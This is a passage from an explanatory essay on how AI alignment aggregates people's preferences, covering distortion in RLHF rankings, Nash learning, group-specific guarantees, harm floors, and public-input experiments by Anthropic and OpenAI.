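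The same calculation affects public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, used the Bradley–Terry formula for its leaderboard. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list.

These are worst cases, and few real groups will look like the anchovy lovers and their indifferent friends. Distortion also depends on the assumptions that the goal is the highest average utility and that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Someone who thinks the anchovy lovers should get anchovy about 4.8 percent of the time, because they are only 4.8 percent of the group, won't see the same loss.

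### Nash learning and better questions

Nash learning from human feedback uses people's comparisons directly to look for a way of answering that they would prefer to any other at least half the time. With a fixed list of answers and no penalty for changing the model, this is the maximal lottery, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise divides the chances among several answers.

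That makes it a better choice than RLHF when preferences form a cycle or when the worst-case average matters most. But with open-ended answers, nobody can solve for the lottery exactly, so developers train the model in repeated contests against versions of itself. Exact duplicates don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can. The guarantee covers only the average for the whole population, so it doesn't help a permanent minority such as MacIver's barbecue lovers.

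Developers can get the missing information more directly by asking better questions. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product favours the first answer. One comparison per person can't show whether a group is indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong opposing views. According to research that Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons per person, or one choice of the best of three answers, can be enough to recover the whole range of tastes under certain conditions. How long somebody takes to decide may also show how strongly they feel. Developers would have to record which judgments came from the same person, which much of today's data collection doesn't do.

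### Different answers for different groups

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want one answer and half want another. If the chatbot picks between the two answers with the same odds for every user, it will satisfy people half the time on average, whatever those odds are. A chatbot that knows which group each user belongs to can satisfy everyone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Developers list the groups in advance, and one person may belong to several. The method needs only one comparison from each person, and it gives every listed group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

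They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They looked at six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. The program learned from one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to check the results. For each method, this table shows the distortion for whichever group it served worst:

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
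|---|---|
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 |
| Coffees chosen at random, with equal chances | 1.12 |
| The new method, treating everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Ordinary Nash learning | 1.28 |

Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group could have enjoyed its coffee 28 percent more with the best fixed mixture for that group. Both methods that treated everybody alike raised the population's average, but each left at least one group worse off than random coffee did. A chatbot with a good average rating may likewise serve some groups badly. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other groups or products.

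The method also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. A chatbot may know that from a user's settings, but people may not want it to sort them by age or gender. The guarantee is also weak for groups that make up only a small part of the data. Other researchers train a separate reward model for each cluster of annotators, or adapt one to each user from a few choices. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that such personal models will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. None of these methods helps when one decision affects everybody, such as who gets a donated kidney.

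### Preventing lies and limiting harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study decisions that affect more than one person. They assume that an AI system repeatedly chooses between two options, and that an option's utility to each person is a weighted sum of its features. They summarise the system's behaviour as one list of numbers, called its impact, which shows how much of each feature its choices deliver on average compared with choosing at random. To measure how well the system serves Alice, we multiply each number by the weight she gives that feature and add up the results.

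This turns a complicated problem about a neural network's settings into one economists know how to solve. The possible impacts form a convex shape, which means any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Designers can look for the possible impact with the highest total welfare, or first limit the search to impacts that meet certain conditions.

One condition is that nobody should gain by lying. A separate vote on each choice meets this condition if the system counts only which option each person prefers and extra support never hurts an option. As with majority voting between two pizzas, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Picking one person at random for each choice and following that person's preference also works. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that designers can build a single model, rather than one per person, that has the same effect on average or comes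 as close to it as they like.

Ordinary RLHF is close to this random ballot. If a model picks each option as often as its fitted scores predict, and faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did, its average effect on everyone is the same as if one randomly chosen annotator had answered each question. If the annotators always choose the option they like better, none of them can gain by misreporting. The equivalence ends once developers push the model to give the higher-scoring answer almost every time, as when it recommended pineapple 96 percent of the time.

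Another condition limits harm by setting a floor for each person's welfare. The designers then find the highest total welfare that keeps everybody above the floor. This has the same result as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. The floor resembles the limited vetoes that protect individuals before a group counts votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't show that it is safe from lying, and, as with those vetoes, somebody could plausibly get more protection by exaggerating a complaint.

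They tried these methods on four sets of real choices. The table shows how much of the highest possible total welfare the random ballot lost, and the average gap between the majority's share of votes and the minority's:

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
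| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 41 points |

In theory, a random ballot can lose nearly all the available welfare, so these losses are moderate. As expected, they are larger where people disagree more. The figures are more trustworthy for kidneys than for cars, because the fitted preferences correctly predicted 88 percent of people's other choices about kidneys but only 60 percent about cars, where guessing would get about half right. The food data came from just 19 people.

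The chatbot data covered 2,387 annotators. The model with the highest total welfare, RLHF and the random ballot each left some of them worse off than random answers would have. A harm limit prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people, which required the model to behave very differently for everyone else.

That is a hard case for the idea of protecting individuals first. Making thousands of others accept worse answers seems wrong if a chatbot's style merely irritates those few people, but justified if its decisions put them in danger. The calculation can't distinguish these cases, because it estimates people's feelings from their choices between answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors and weights has a lot of power. They add that RLHF already gives some people more weight than others, depending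 on whom the developers hire as annotators.

### Asking the public

A few developers have asked members of the public what rules an AI model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. The two organizations looked for principles that had support across groups that otherwise tended to vote differently, and Anthropic trained a model to follow those principles.

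In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), this model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On controversial topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment is good evidence that developers can use public input without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, since a bias test doesn't measure that. People also voted on each principle separately, so, as with pizza toppings, few may have wanted the complete list.

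OpenAI funded several experiments with other ways of collecting opinions. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, a team called Inclusive.AI let people spread voting tokens over many statements, putting more on the ones they cared about. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. They also had trouble reaching people with poor access to technology, which can skew the results. If opinions shift that quickly, a company could get different rules by running its survey a week later, so a single consultation is an unreliable basis for lasting rules.

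OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't.

The participants ranked several possible answers to each prompt. In a follow-up post, OpenAI explains that participants then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. A positive number meant the answer should meet the criterion, and a negative number meant it shouldn't. The size of the number showed how much the person cared, which a simple comparison leaves out. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated those, so an idea that only one person thought of couldn't gain wider support. Anthropic's participants, by contrast, could vote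 on each other's suggestions.

The companies kept the final say in both projects. Anthropic decided how to train a model on the public's principles, and OpenAI decided which disagreements would change its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback, which is a smaller role than voting on the rules. OpenAI also says that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. Consulting the public gives a company better information about what people want, but if the company can overrule the results, one institution still decides how the AI should behave.
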